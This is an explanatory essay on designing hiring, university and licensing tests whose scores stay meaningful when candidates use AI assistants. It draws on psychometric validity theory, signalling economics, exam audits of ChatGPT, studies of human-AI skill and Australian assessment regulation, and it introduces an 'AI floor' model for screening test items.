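# Designing Skill Tests That Stay Valid When Candidates Use AI

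## What a skill test measures and how an AI assistant changes it

A skill test is a set of tasks that an employer, a school or a licensing body gives people to judge an ability it cannot observe directly. Companies use them to choose among applicants, and universities use them to award marks and degrees. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, candidates have had AI assistants that can do many of these tasks for them. Some employers and teachers now allow candidates to use these assistants, but they still need scores that depend on the candidate.

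Suppose a company asks two applicants to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and to fix the code. The first has traced faults like this for years. The second learned to program recently and could not start the task alone. Both paste the task into the same AI assistant, submit its answer and score 90 out of 100. The company learns that the assistant can fix the fault, but nothing new about which applicant to hire. A third applicant, somewhat better than the second, works without the assistant on principle and scores 70, which ranks below the second applicant's score.

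### Constructs, validity and reliability

In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, the construct is the attribute that a test is designed to measure, in this case skill at debugging. An item is one question or task in the test. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the scores. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores rather than to the test itself, because scores depend on the people answering and the setting as well as on the items. If candidates begin using AI, the scores on a debugging task can therefore come to support a quite different conclusion in 2026 than they did in 2019, even if the task's wording stays the same.

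Reliability is the consistency of scores across repetitions of a test. A candidate's mark may change if they take another version with different tasks or if another rater marks their work. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the US professional standards for testing, counts both as sources of error. In the simplest theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. Adding similar tasks raises reliability. If one task has reliability ρ, then k similar tasks have a combined reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so five tasks with a reliability of 0.3 each reach about 0.68 together.

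However, a test can have high reliability even when candidates copy. If the same candidates copy every time they take it, they get the same high marks each time, and the reliability figure looks excellent.

The debugging exercise is also a work sample, a test in which the candidate does a piece of the actual job. Work samples have a good reputation for predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and later performance at work or in study. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites a well-known meta-analysis that placed them, with structured interviews, among the strongest predictors of job performance. Later researchers revised the figures substantially because earlier analysts had overcorrected for a narrow range of scores, which arises because employers see job performance only for the people they hire. Another reason for caution is that the meta-analyses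 of work samples cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) date from 1998 and 2005, when no candidate had a tool that could complete the sample on its own.

### Two threats to the meaning of a score

Messick named two major threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, as a debugging test would if every fault in it were a typing error. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ because of something other than the construct. For example, hard wording in a test of subject knowledge lowers the scores of poor readers. Scores can also be raised, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test or a musician has already practised the piece set for sight-reading. Messick called this construct-irrelevant easiness.

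A copied AI answer is a case of construct-irrelevant easiness. Peh and colleagues, who design a test of AI use called the SIAA Standard, call it a "new and unusually powerful source" of the problem. The effect on the results depends on how many people copy. If everyone does, the marks bunch together and the employer notices that the test has stopped working. If half do, the spread of marks looks normal, but the marks partly rank people by their willingness to copy, and an applicant who refuses can come last. The usual consistency checks miss construct-irrelevant variance because it is reliable; Messick described it as "excess reliable variance".

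Whether an assistant's help is irrelevant to what a test measures depends on the construct. Messick called such questions "tricky and contentious." In his example from mathematics teaching, skill at communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is a proper part of the broader construct that US teachers called mathematical power. Similarly, an assistant contaminates a test of unaided debugging, but if the job consists of debugging with an assistant, banning one reduces contamination while leaving out part of the construct. Plain copying is a problem under either definition, because the copier adds nothing that anyone else couldn't add just as easily.

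### What a good score costs the candidate

Economists reach a similar result by asking what candidates must do to get a good score. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who cannot see how productive applicants are and so rely on signals, which are observable attributes that applicants can change. His main example was education. He argued that a signal separates applicants only if it costs less for the more productive ones, counting time and mental strain as costs along with money. If it costs everyone the same, applicants facing the same wages all make the same choice, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A test score differs from a year of schooling, but the same condition applies if the cost is the study and effort a candidate needs to reach the score.

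In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Reaching level y of the signal costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers stay below the threshold if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must exceed 1. More productive workers reach it if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

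Now suppose the threshold is 1.5 and an assistant gets anyone over it for 0.1, which covers a subscription and a few minutes of their time.

| | Less productive | More productive |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the employer | 1 | 2 |
| Pay without the mark | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of the mark, unaided | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Pay minus cost, unaided | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Cost of the mark, with the assistant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pay minus cost, with the assistant | 1.9 | 1.9 |

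Without the assistant, only the more productive candidates gain by trying for the mark. With it, both groups gain, so the employer pays 2 for a mixed pool. If the groups are equal in size, the average hire is worth 1.5, and the employer will pay no more than that for the mark once it learns this. That can take a while, because in Spence's model employers revise their beliefs only after seeing new hires at work. Raising the threshold doesn't help if candidates can use the assistant to reach the higher one just as easily. The employer needs a task on which, even with the assistant, the effort required outweighs a gain of 1 for unskilled candidates but not for skilled ones.

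Something close to this happened at Brown University in spring 2026. *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on the case. The economist Roberto Serrano switched a difficult course to take-home exams, and enrolment, normally no more than 30, rose to 86. He made the midterm harder than in earlier years, when averages ran from 65 to 80, but the average was 96 out of 100, with 40 perfect scores. He then moved the final into an exam room. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more did not attend, and 22 of those 27 had scored 100 on the midterm. The students who sat the final averaged 48.

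The take-home test allowed unlimited time as well as access to AI, and the students who left cannot be compared, so the fall from 96 to 48 does not measure how much students copied. The departures may be more informative than the averages, because more than half of the students with perfect scores chose not to take the test that would have checked their result.

### Books, calculators and assistants

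Tests have adapted to new tools before, and the open-book exam is the oldest case. The research on it that Peh and colleagues review is mixed. One systematic review found that scores tended to be higher in closed-book exams, especially when students prepared more for them. In experiments, open-book scores were higher at first but equal on a delayed test. Examiners still learned that open-book questions have to require students to apply facts, because they can look the facts up.

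Calculators led to more systematic changes. The SAT, the US college admission test, began to permit them in 1994, and a study by Bridgeman and colleagues the following year found that their effect varied from item to item. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of what pupils know, classifies its mathematics questions accordingly. NCES's *What Does the NAEP Mathematics Assessment Measure?* gives the three categories:

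- A calculator-inactive question neither requires nor suggests a calculator.
- A calculator-neutral question can do without one, though some students might choose to use it.
- A calculator-active question is very difficult to solve without one.

Students take about two-thirds of the assessment without a calculator. The National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the survey, bases the decision to allow one on the skill an item is meant to measure. An item on computational fluency should bar calculators, because a calculator's answer is not evidence of the student's skill. On a multistep problem in context, a calculator can improve the evidence by keeping weak arithmetic from hiding sound reasoning. In the sections that allow calculators, the Board also wants limits on what they can do, so that students cannot bypass the intended skill.

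That scheme works because a calculator does only a small part of the work in a good question. The student still has to decide what to calculate, just as the reader of an open book still has to apply what is in it. An AI assistant can often make those decisions too and return a finished answer. Designers also can't script the assistant to behave the same way for everyone, as the OECD's PISA survey did with students' computer-controlled partners in 2015. Peh and colleagues point out that a script would remove the assistant's mistakes, and handling those mistakes is part of the skill. They propose instead showing, before any candidate sees an item, that the AI alone does not pass it. An item's "AI floor" is their term for the chance of passing it with the best effortless strategy.

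Some people in the hiring business think the open-book comparison still holds. For *How is AI changing interview processes?* (2025), Aline Lerner surveyed 67 interviewers, most of them at the largest technology firms, and 75% thought that AI help lets weaker candidates pass coding interviews they would otherwise fail. Lerner replies that an open-book test evaluates something different and arguably harder. The head of CoderPad, which sells interview software, described tasks that give candidates a short time to add a feature to a code base of 1,000 to 2,000 lines, and called them impossible without AI. Both views are opinions, since the survey did not track how anyone performed after being hired. A task that is impossible without AI may also be one that the AI can do without the candidate, and the task's length does not show whether it is.

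### What AI can do alone, and the trouble with bans

As of late 2026, an AI assistant can complete many of the written, coding and quantitative tasks traditionally used in tests, and the candidate only has to paste in the question. When Serrano and his graduate students put the Brown midterm through ChatGPT, they got results similar to the suspicious scripts. Across about 700 simulated runs, Peh and colleagues found that a current model working alone neutralised many of the usual ways of making a task harder. Light rewording had failed well before that, in an experiment that Lerner's company ran about a year and a half before the survey. Candidates who cheated with ChatGPT did about as well on slightly altered versions of well-known programming questions as on the originals. Fully custom questions mostly held up at the time, but the models they were tested against are now more than two years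 old.

A ban on AI assistants is hard to enforce in a remote test, because the examiner sees only what the candidate's camera and screen show, and a second device can sit outside both. Among interviewers at the largest firms in Lerner's survey, 81% suspected candidates of using AI to cheat, while about a third had caught someone. Some suspicions may be wrong, so the gap does not measure how much cheating went undetected, but it shows that interviewers can seldom settle the question. Only 11% said that their company used detection software, nearly all of them at Meta, where interviewers also require candidates to share the whole screen and turn off background blur. Inspecting the finished work does not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably tell from a text who wrote it. An unenforced ban also distorts the scores by putting the candidates who obey it at a disadvantage.

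In-person supervision closes some of these gaps, and Google had finished a pilot of in-person engineering interviews by October 2025. But supervision does not close all of them. In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), one expert called a New Zealand case involving AI glasses "the tip of the iceberg" and said that banning the technology would not solve the assessment problem. Universities disagree about what to do instead. A professor at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted by Cawley in *'Online exams are now a waste of time'* (2026), has given up on online exams and on grading homework. A provost takes nearly the opposite view in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), arguing that exams without technology are a poor test of students' skills.

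## Deciding whether to test people with AI, without it, or both

The two sides in the dispute over exam halls disagree partly because they want to measure different things. A test can measure what a person does unaided, what they do with an AI assistant, or both, with a score for each. Designers have to choose before they write any tasks, because the choice determines whether the assistant's help distorts the score or is part of the skill being measured.

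### Effects with a technology and effects of it

In 1991 the educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon, with David Perkins and Tamar Globerson, distinguished two ways a technology can affect what people can do. Effects *with* a technology are what a person achieves while using it. Effects *of* a technology are changes in the person's own ability that remain after they stop using it. For example, when a driver reaches an unfamiliar address by following satellite navigation, that is an effect with the device. If a year of following it leaves the driver worse at finding the way without it, that is an effect of the device.

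A single unaided test shows only how well someone can do now. To learn whether using an AI assistant improved or weakened that skill, a teacher would have to compare the result with an earlier test, or with the results of similar students who did not use the assistant. Teachers need to know this when deciding whether to allow AI in homework, but employers rarely do.

Peh and colleagues organise their test's scoring around the distinction. They mark the delivered work without asking who or what wrote each part, because the person who delivers it is accountable for it. They then measure the person's understanding separately, with the AI switched off.

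### Which decisions need which score

A licence allows someone to practise for years in situations that the examiner cannot foresee, including some in which the AI assistant is unavailable or wrong. That is a strong reason to test safety-critical skills without AI. If practitioners use AI routinely, the licensing body can add a part with AI, but a high mark there should not make up for a dangerous gap in the unaided part. Licensing exams already have similar rules. Peh and colleagues note that some critical errors fail a candidate regardless of their other marks.

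An employer needs to know how well the applicant will do a particular job with the tools that come with it. If the staff use AI every day, a test that allows AI resembles the job more closely. A score earned without AI is still useful if the employee must catch the AI's mistakes or sometimes work on data that the company won't send to an AI provider. How much unaided skill a person needs to supervise an AI is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from job to job.

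Course grades serve at least two purposes. Teachers of a second programming course use marks from the first to judge what students can build on, which calls for an unaided test. Employers use the degree as a whole to judge what a graduate can do, and that increasingly includes work with AI. Many course descriptions list outcomes such as "students can write a program that sorts records" without mentioning tools, so a university has to rewrite these outcomes before it can choose a test. Some people want degrees to certify unaided work in particular, and Times Higher Education's *New ‘trust mark’ promises to certify ‘personally earned’ degrees* (2026) covers a proposed standard of that kind, backed by a former Australian chief scientist.

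### Whether skill with AI is a separate ability

One score would be enough if the people who do best alone were always the people who do best with AI. The main evidence on this comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), an experiment using 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard benchmark for AI models. Paid participants recruited online each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random. Half had to attempt each of the nine questions themselves before consulting the chatbot. Everyone earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers also tested each model alone on every question 50 times.

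A model's accuracy on a question was a poor predictor of how well people did on it with the model's help. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been around 0.9 if people with AI had performed like the AI. When answering in free text, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on average, but the gap between people using the two models was under 10 points. Users left out parts of the question when they typed it in, which hurt them with the stronger model, and they sometimes noticed errors, which helped them with the weaker one. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, and many would have scored higher by pasting in the question and copying the answer.

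Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed these data, using 11,008 answers from 667 people, to ask whether individuals differ in how well they work with AI. Their method was item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. They gave each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI:

- P(correct alone) = logistic(θ − β)
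- P(correct with AI) = logistic(κ − (β + γ))

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), β is the question's difficulty for a person working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when AI is available. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone whose ability is one unit above it has a 73% chance.

Participants answered 55.5% of questions correctly when working alone. Llama raised the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 16 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 24. A model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted held-out answers better than a model with one ability, by about five standard errors. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54). In a subsample that answered six questions alone rather than three, it was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). The higher figure probably deserves more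 weight, because three questions are a poor measure of anyone's unaided ability.

If people's abilities with and without AI are normally distributed with correlation ρ, whichever of two random people does better without AI has a ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π chance of also doing better with it. That chance is 61% when ρ is 0.34 and 72% when ρ is 0.64, compared with 50% if the abilities were unrelated. An employer who tests only unaided skill would therefore rank many pairs of applicants in the wrong order for work with AI.

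Unaided ability still mattered when people had AI, but about half as much as when they worked alone. One extra unit of ability would raise a 50% chance of answering correctly to about 61% with AI, compared with 73% without it. The spread of ability also shrank by 59% with AI, partly because the best participants had little room to improve on multiple-choice questions. A test that allows AI will therefore tend to distinguish less between people unless its tasks are harder.

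It is less clear what the separate ability, κ, consists of. People gained from AI even on questions it could not answer alone, and their skill on those questions correlated at 0.80 with their skill on questions it could answer. This suggests that κ is more than a willingness to copy, and it is encouraging for designers who want to use only tasks that the AI cannot do alone. Riedl and Weidmann also had language models rate each person's prompts for signs of theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what another party knows and intends. People with higher ratings performed better with AI, but the ratings had no clear link to performance alone. However, a well-specified prompt can get a good answer without any such reasoning, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link.

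They found a different pattern in an older dataset, in which 1,621 people received advice from an AI but could not ask it questions. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong. Participants differed almost as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. A candidate who trusts everything the AI says will look skilled with a good model and careless with a bad one, so a score earned with AI depends partly on which AI the candidate had. This is a reason to use a pinned model, which means giving all candidates the same fixed model and instructions.

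These results support treating skill with AI as a separate construct, but they don't provide a test of it. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about any individual's ability. Each participant worked in one session, on one subject, with one model that is now well behind the best, so nobody can tell from these data whether the skill carries over to another week, subject or assistant. Employers also can't just ask people how good they are with AI. A review cited by Peh and colleagues found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which measured performance.

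### Rules about AI and changes to the task

Universities first responded to AI mostly by telling students how they may use it. The AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the best-known schemes. Its revised version has five levels: no AI, AI for planning, AI as a collaborator, full use of AI, and exploration of new uses. A teacher picks the level that suits the learning outcome and announces it with the assignment. Simpler "traffic light" schemes label each task red, amber or green.

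In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu call such measures discursive changes because they alter what teachers tell students but not the task itself. Their success depends on "student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance", according to the definition that Duke Kunshan University quotes. A structural change alters the mechanics of the assessment. If a teacher writes "use AI only for brainstorming" above a take-home essay, a student can still submit an essay written entirely by AI. Having students write part of the essay in a supervised room enforces the limit whether or not they agree with it. Corbin and colleagues conclude that universities should focus on structural changes.

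Carrigan (2026) replies that this undervalues clear rules. Rules start conversations about AI in which shared norms can develop, and they allow more precise misconduct procedures, since a university can hardly punish students for breaking a rule it never set. Corbin and colleagues answer, in effect, that writing rules takes time away from redesign. Carrigan makes a good case about teaching, but Corbin and colleagues are right that, for measurement, a mark earned under an unenforceable rule doesn't show whether the student followed it. Students working at home can choose any of the five levels of the AI Assessment Scale, regardless of which one the assessor sets.

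The University of Sydney's two-lane approach builds this point into a policy. Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia summarises it in a case study published alongside *Upcoming webinar* on the website of Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency. Lane one consists of secure assessments, which are supervised and held at key points in a course to confirm that students have met its outcomes. Lane two consists of open assessments, which mainly help students learn and let them use AI if they acknowledge it. The lanes differ in supervision, and a secure assessment can still allow AI. Staff can provide a fixed version of a model in the exam room, and probably should if the university wants a trustworthy score for skill with AI, because at home another person could be operating the assistant.

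Curtis supports secure assessment of the main outcomes but has criticised two lanes as an "all-or-none" choice. Teachers sometimes have educational reasons to limit AI in work they cannot supervise, for instance when students need to practise composing an argument in an essay. Benito Cao of the University of Adelaide describes a "middle lane" for such essays. Students can use AI for ideas and expression but must declare it in an appendix, and they may have to discuss the essay before they receive a mark. Supervised work counts for 30% to 50% of the total mark, and staff compare it with the essay if they have doubts.

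Weighting alone gives less protection than it seems to. If the pass mark is 50, supervised work carries 30% and a copied essay earns 80 out of 100, the essay contributes 56 marks, so the student passes even with zero on the supervised work, unless someone becomes suspicious. At a weight of 50%, the same student needs 20 out of 100 under supervision. A hurdle prevents this by requiring students to pass the supervised task to pass the course, whatever they earn elsewhere.

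### What the Australian regulator requires

TEQSA has moved from asking universities for plans towards enforcement. In 2024 it required every provider to submit an action plan on generative AI. The plans had to be "actionable" and have realistic timelines, according to iTnews' *Australian higher education providers to be asked for GenAI action plans*. The following year it published *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), which it had commissioned from a group of mostly university-based specialists. They judge that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible", and warn that in most cases a teacher who allows any use of AI in effect allows AI to do the whole task. The remaining options are to permit AI, design a task in which it makes no difference, or supervise.

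The guidance then compares securing assessments in each subject with securing them across a whole degree. Securing at least one task in every subject, which Lodge and colleagues make a hurdle, is quick to introduce and easy to explain to employers. But it involves dozens of tasks and relies on every coordinator being able to secure one. Planning across a degree requires fewer secure assessments and can test skills that span several subjects. But it takes far more coordination and suits professional degrees better than flexible ones, where Lodge and colleagues know of few successful examples. Some universities combine the two approaches. Danny Liu helped to design Sydney's two lanes and co-wrote both *Talk is cheap* and this guidance. Phillip Dawson also co-wrote both documents, so the agreement among the three sources should not count as three independent endorsements.

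Unlike the guidance, Threshold Standard 1.4.4 is binding. It requires providers to show that students have achieved the specified learning outcomes, and Lodge and colleagues argue that inappropriate AI use puts compliance at risk. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025) reported that TEQSA would take "a regulatory approach" to AI risks in 2026. The government's July 2026 amendments to the standards dealt with university governance and racism, although the Australian Department of Education has also held a consultation that covers generative AI.

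Providers may soon face higher penalties for breaching the Threshold Standards. In *Address to TEQSA Conference 2026*, Clare (2026), the education minister, announced a bill that would make compliance with the standards a condition of registration, let TEQSA order a provider to fix a breach, and raise civil penalties to more than A$2 million. Norton (2026) explains in *TEQSA reform legislation* that TEQSA must currently assess compliance, impose a condition and wait for the provider to breach it before seeking a penalty, and that the bill removes one of those steps. The government introduced the bill on parliament's last sitting day of 2026, and a Senate inquiry is taking submissions until 15 January. The minister's speech on the bill did not mention AI, but a university that could not show what its students had learned could be fined more quickly under the new rules. England's regulator,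 the Office for Students, has taken a similar position, and EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that sanctions are possible there too.

### The inclusion objection to supervised exams

More supervision can exclude students who enrol online because they have jobs, care for relatives or live far from a campus. TEQSA itself credits wholly online degrees with supporting equitable access. A timed, handwritten exam can also penalise students with disabilities, students with severe anxiety and those working in a second language. If the course is not meant to teach speed or handwriting, these penalties add construct-irrelevant variance, which makes the scores less valid as well as less fair.

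Defenders of secure assessment reply that it does not have to be a timed exam. Lodge and colleagues list oral presentations, tasks in class and supervised practical demonstrations among the alternatives, and they warn universities against relying too heavily on exams. Planning assessment across a degree can also reduce how often students have to appear in person. Unsupervised tests are also unfair, because they favour students who can pay for a stronger model and penalise those who obey a ban on AI.

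The reply is convincing for campus courses with enough money and staff to offer a choice of formats. It is less convincing for a student five hours from the nearest supervised room. A format that suits one student can also harm another, as an oral presentation may for someone who stammers. Whether to allow assistive software has to be decided for each task. A tool that only reads questions aloud doesn't change what a statistics test measures, but a general assistant that reads them aloud can also answer them.

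### What teachers and interviewers reported in 2026

Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Four Years of GenAI*, surveyed 56 university computing teachers and 24 people who hire software engineers. Among the teachers, 78% had changed their assessments because of AI, half of them substantially. The most common changes made students perform live, with 84% introducing or increasing oral exams or interviews and 66% doing the same with supervised work in class. Most teachers (71%) would accept code written by AI if the student fully understood it, but only 30% thought they could reliably detect such code often or always. All of them gave students some guidance on AI use, yet 64% believed students used AI more than they reported. If they are right, this supports the case against relying on rules.

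Among the hiring professionals, 83% used AI at work often or always and none answered "rarely" or "never", but only half let candidates use it in technical interviews. Those who allowed it did so mostly because the job involves it, while those who forbade it mainly wanted to see baseline skills. Although 58% had changed their criteria for judging candidates, only 33% worked for an organisation with an official policy on the matter. Three quarters said AI had made it harder to assess candidates' true proficiency. Only 27% were very or extremely confident that their interviews could distinguish genuine skill from AI-assisted work, while 36% were moderately confident and another 36% were slightly or not at all confident.

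Teachers and hiring professionals largely agreed on what graduates need. Their importance ratings showed no statistically significant difference for any of the twelve skills, and 93% of teachers and all of the hiring professionals rated critical evaluation of AI output as very or extremely important. They disagreed about how well graduates perform, with significant differences on six skills, all of them technical fundamentals such as debugging and code comprehension. Two-thirds of hiring professionals saw a significant gap in code review, while 23% of teachers rated graduates as weak at it. People who work with AI every day still find new graduates weak in these fundamentals, which is an argument for measuring those skills separately.

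The percentages are rough. Mahmoud and colleagues recruited through their own networks and social media and asked recipients to pass the survey on, so the respondents do not represent teachers or employers in general. The 27% appears to be 6 of the 22 people who answered the question, and even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 48%. The comparison of graduates is even weaker, because teachers rated proficiency while employers rated gaps, and the two groups judged different graduates.

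### A choice for one job and one course

The online shop that charges some customers twice needs an engineer who will work with an assistant every day and be responsible for changes to the payment system, so it should test applicants both with and without AI. In the longer part of the test, each applicant gets the same fixed version of an assistant and a small copy of the system, and must find and repair the fault. In a supervised half-hour without AI, the applicant reads a short piece of code and a log and explains how a retry could trigger a second charge. The company sets a minimum score for the part without AI by trying it on engineers whose work it already trusts, then ranks everyone above the minimum by their score in the part with AI. The beginner who scored 90 by copying would probably miss the minimum. The applicant who refuses to use AI would pass it but rank lower in the other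 part, which the company can justify because working with an assistant is part of the job. The ranking measures applicants' skill only if the assistant cannot repair the fault on its own.

Suppose a university's second-year statistics course for biology students aims to teach them to judge whether data support a claim, a skill later courses assume, and to complete an analysis with current tools. The university could test both in one secure session in a computer room. In the first hour, students would work without AI to interpret unfamiliar results and find the flaw in a published analysis, and they would have to pass this part to pass the course. In the second hour, they would analyse a new dataset with an AI assistant supplied by the university. Earlier in the term, they would do a take-home project using any AI they like. It would earn only feedback and a simple pass, so copying it could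 not raise anyone's grade. Because the course does not aim to teach speed, the time limits can be generous for everyone, and fewer students will have to apply for extra time.

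## Measuring how well the AI does without the candidate

Before the online shop uses its debugging task, it needs to know how often the assistant repairs the fault by itself. The simplest way to find out is to give the assistant the task and mark the result. University teachers were doing this with their own exams by early 2023. Peh and colleagues have since turned the practice into a measurement with a formula and a margin of error.

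### Audits of university exams

Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment*, tested the free version of ChatGPT on the assessments of ten engineering subjects at seven Australian universities. They first pasted in each task as written. If the answer would have failed, they reworded the prompt and recorded how much rewording was needed to pass. A "minor" change specified the structure and content ChatGPT should produce. A "major" change required a student who already understood what the answer should look like. ChatGPT passed physics with 56.9% and mathematics with 58%, although many of the questions needed reworking. Its final answers in mathematics were often wrong, but partial marks for correct steps raised its result to a pass. The marks are long out of date, but the effort ratings are still useful because they show which passes required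 some knowledge of engineering and which anyone could get.

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger audit from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. It tested GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from 50 courses, using eight ways of prompting. GPT-4 scored 55.9% when asked directly and 65.1% when told to reason before answering. The majority result across the eight prompts was 65.8%, which Borges and colleagues treat as the score of a student who knows nothing about the subject. At least one prompt produced a correct answer for 85.1% of questions, but a student would have to recognise the right answer among wrong ones to benefit from that.

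Borges and colleagues also looked at whether harder questions would solve the problem, and called them a "half-solution". GPT-4 did worse on questions that instructors rated harder, but so did students. In bachelor's courses, its accuracy differed by only 11.5 percentage points between "easy" and "hard" questions. Borges and colleagues left out questions with diagrams or graphs, so the results apply only to text-only questions.

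Researchers at the University of Illinois used a free version of ChatGPT to complete every assignment in an aerospace control course with as little effort as possible. It earned 82%, compared with a class average of about 85%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Can ChatGPT pass your college class?* On open-ended questions it earned only 62%. By February 2025, Newton and Jones had concluded from a review of the evidence that ChatGPT completes essays and multiple-choice exams to a very high standard (*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators*, 2025).

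Hinchcliffe, Fergani and Zajitschek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Academic Integrity*, compared ChatGPT-4 with students on 131 assessments from 40 modules in biology and environmental science at a UK university. ChatGPT-4 did best on tests and exams, especially multiple-choice ones, and on some essays. It did badly on work that involved collecting data in class or collaborating, and on reports, posters and presentations. Some of these weaknesses will last longer than others. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a better chatbot can write a better report, but it still cannot collect data in a laboratory for a student.

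Repeating an audit with the same simple prompt can miss improvements in AI performance. Hunt and Di Miceli (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of 3 Large Language Models in Higher Education*, had three free chatbots write essays in April 2024 and again in February 2026. Marks rose in computer science education but not in biomedical science, and the overall change was not statistically significant. With six essays per chatbot each time, the comparison could detect only large changes. It is also weak evidence of how well a student could do by paying for a stronger model or writing a second prompt.

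Most of these audits report averages, but a test designer needs to know the AI's success rate on each question. An AI that averages 66% on an exam might have a 66% chance of answering each question correctly, which would compromise all of them. Or it might always get the same two-thirds right and the rest wrong, in which case a third of the exam still works well.

### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues start from the same kind of curve that Riedl and Weidmann used for people with and without AI. The chance that a person can do the human part of an item is

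F(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the person's ability, and the chance of a correct answer is 50% when θ equals the item's difficulty, here written b. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.

They then assume that a person who can do the human part passes, while a person who cannot falls back on a cheap strategy, such as pasting the task into the AI and submitting the reply. The cheap strategy passes with probability c, the AI floor. The chance of passing is therefore

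P(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − F(θ))c = c + (1 − c)F(θ)

If c is 0.3, a person with no skill passes 30% of the time, and a person whose ability equals the difficulty passes 65% of the time. If c is 1, everybody passes, so the item doesn't measure skill.

Psychometricians have used this formula since the 1960s for multiple-choice tests, where c is the chance that a person who doesn't know the answer guesses it. The number of options limits how well blind guessing can work, to a quarter of the time with four options, but an AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on what the model can do with that item. Testers estimate the guessing rate from real candidates' answers, but they can run the AI to measure its floor before any candidate takes the test.

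Peh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification, since real candidates mix strategies, edit some of the AI's output and sometimes fail tasks they could do. It also implies that everyone who lacks the skill is willing to copy. An applicant who refuses to use AI passes with probability F(θ) rather than P(θ). If c = 0.3 and the applicant's ability equals the difficulty, that probability is 50% instead of 65%. A high floor therefore does more harm among real applicants than the formula implies.

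For tasks that earn partial marks, Peh and colleagues define an item's headroom as the share of the marks that the best low-effort strategy fails to earn. Both applicants scored 90 out of 100 on the debugging task by copying, so its headroom was 0.1, and even a perfect engineer could have beaten them by only 10 marks.

### What a floor costs

A floor makes each item less informative, so the test has to be longer. Item information measures how precisely an item distinguishes people near a given ability. It equals the squared slope of the curve P(θ), divided by P(θ)(1 − P(θ)). The cost is easiest to see for a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty:

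- Without a floor, the chance of passing is 1/2 and the slope is a/4. The information is (a/4)² divided by 1/4, which is a²/4.
- With a floor of c, the chance of passing is (1 + c)/2, the chance of failing is (1 − c)/2 and the slope is (1 − c)a/4. The information is (a²/4) × (1 − c)/(1 + c).

The item therefore keeps (1 − c)/(1 + c) of its information. The slope is flatter because gaining skill raises the chance of passing by less when the AI already supplies part of that chance.

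Information adds up across items, so a test whose items all have a floor of c needs (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many items for the same precision. A 20-item test with no floors would need 38 items (20 × 1.3/0.7, rounded up) if every item had a floor of 0.3, and 60 if every item had a floor of 0.5. If the designer kept to 20 items, the standard error of each person's estimated ability would grow by 36% at a floor of 0.3 and by 73% at 0.5. Neither option is attractive for work samples that take half an hour each.

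The loss is larger for weaker candidates. An item keeps 1 − c/P(θ) of its information. With a floor of 0.3, it keeps 68% for someone who could do the human part 90% of the time, but only 19% for someone who could do it 10% of the time. Most passes among weak candidates come from the AI, so their results barely separate people with a little skill from people with none.

### Estimating the floor before the test

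Peh and colleagues call their procedure the Copy & Paste Test. Put as a sequence of steps, their rule for admitting an item works as follows:

1. The designer sets a ceiling for the floor, such as 0.10.
2. The designer gives the item to the pinned model many times, using a cheap strategy, and marks each result as if a candidate had submitted it.
3. From the number of passes, the designer calculates the highest floor that is still plausible.
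4. If that figure is at or below the ceiling for every cheap strategy tried, the item can go into the test. If not, the designer revises the item and tests it again.
5. The designer also confirms that a careful user can reach full marks, since an impossible task has a low floor too.

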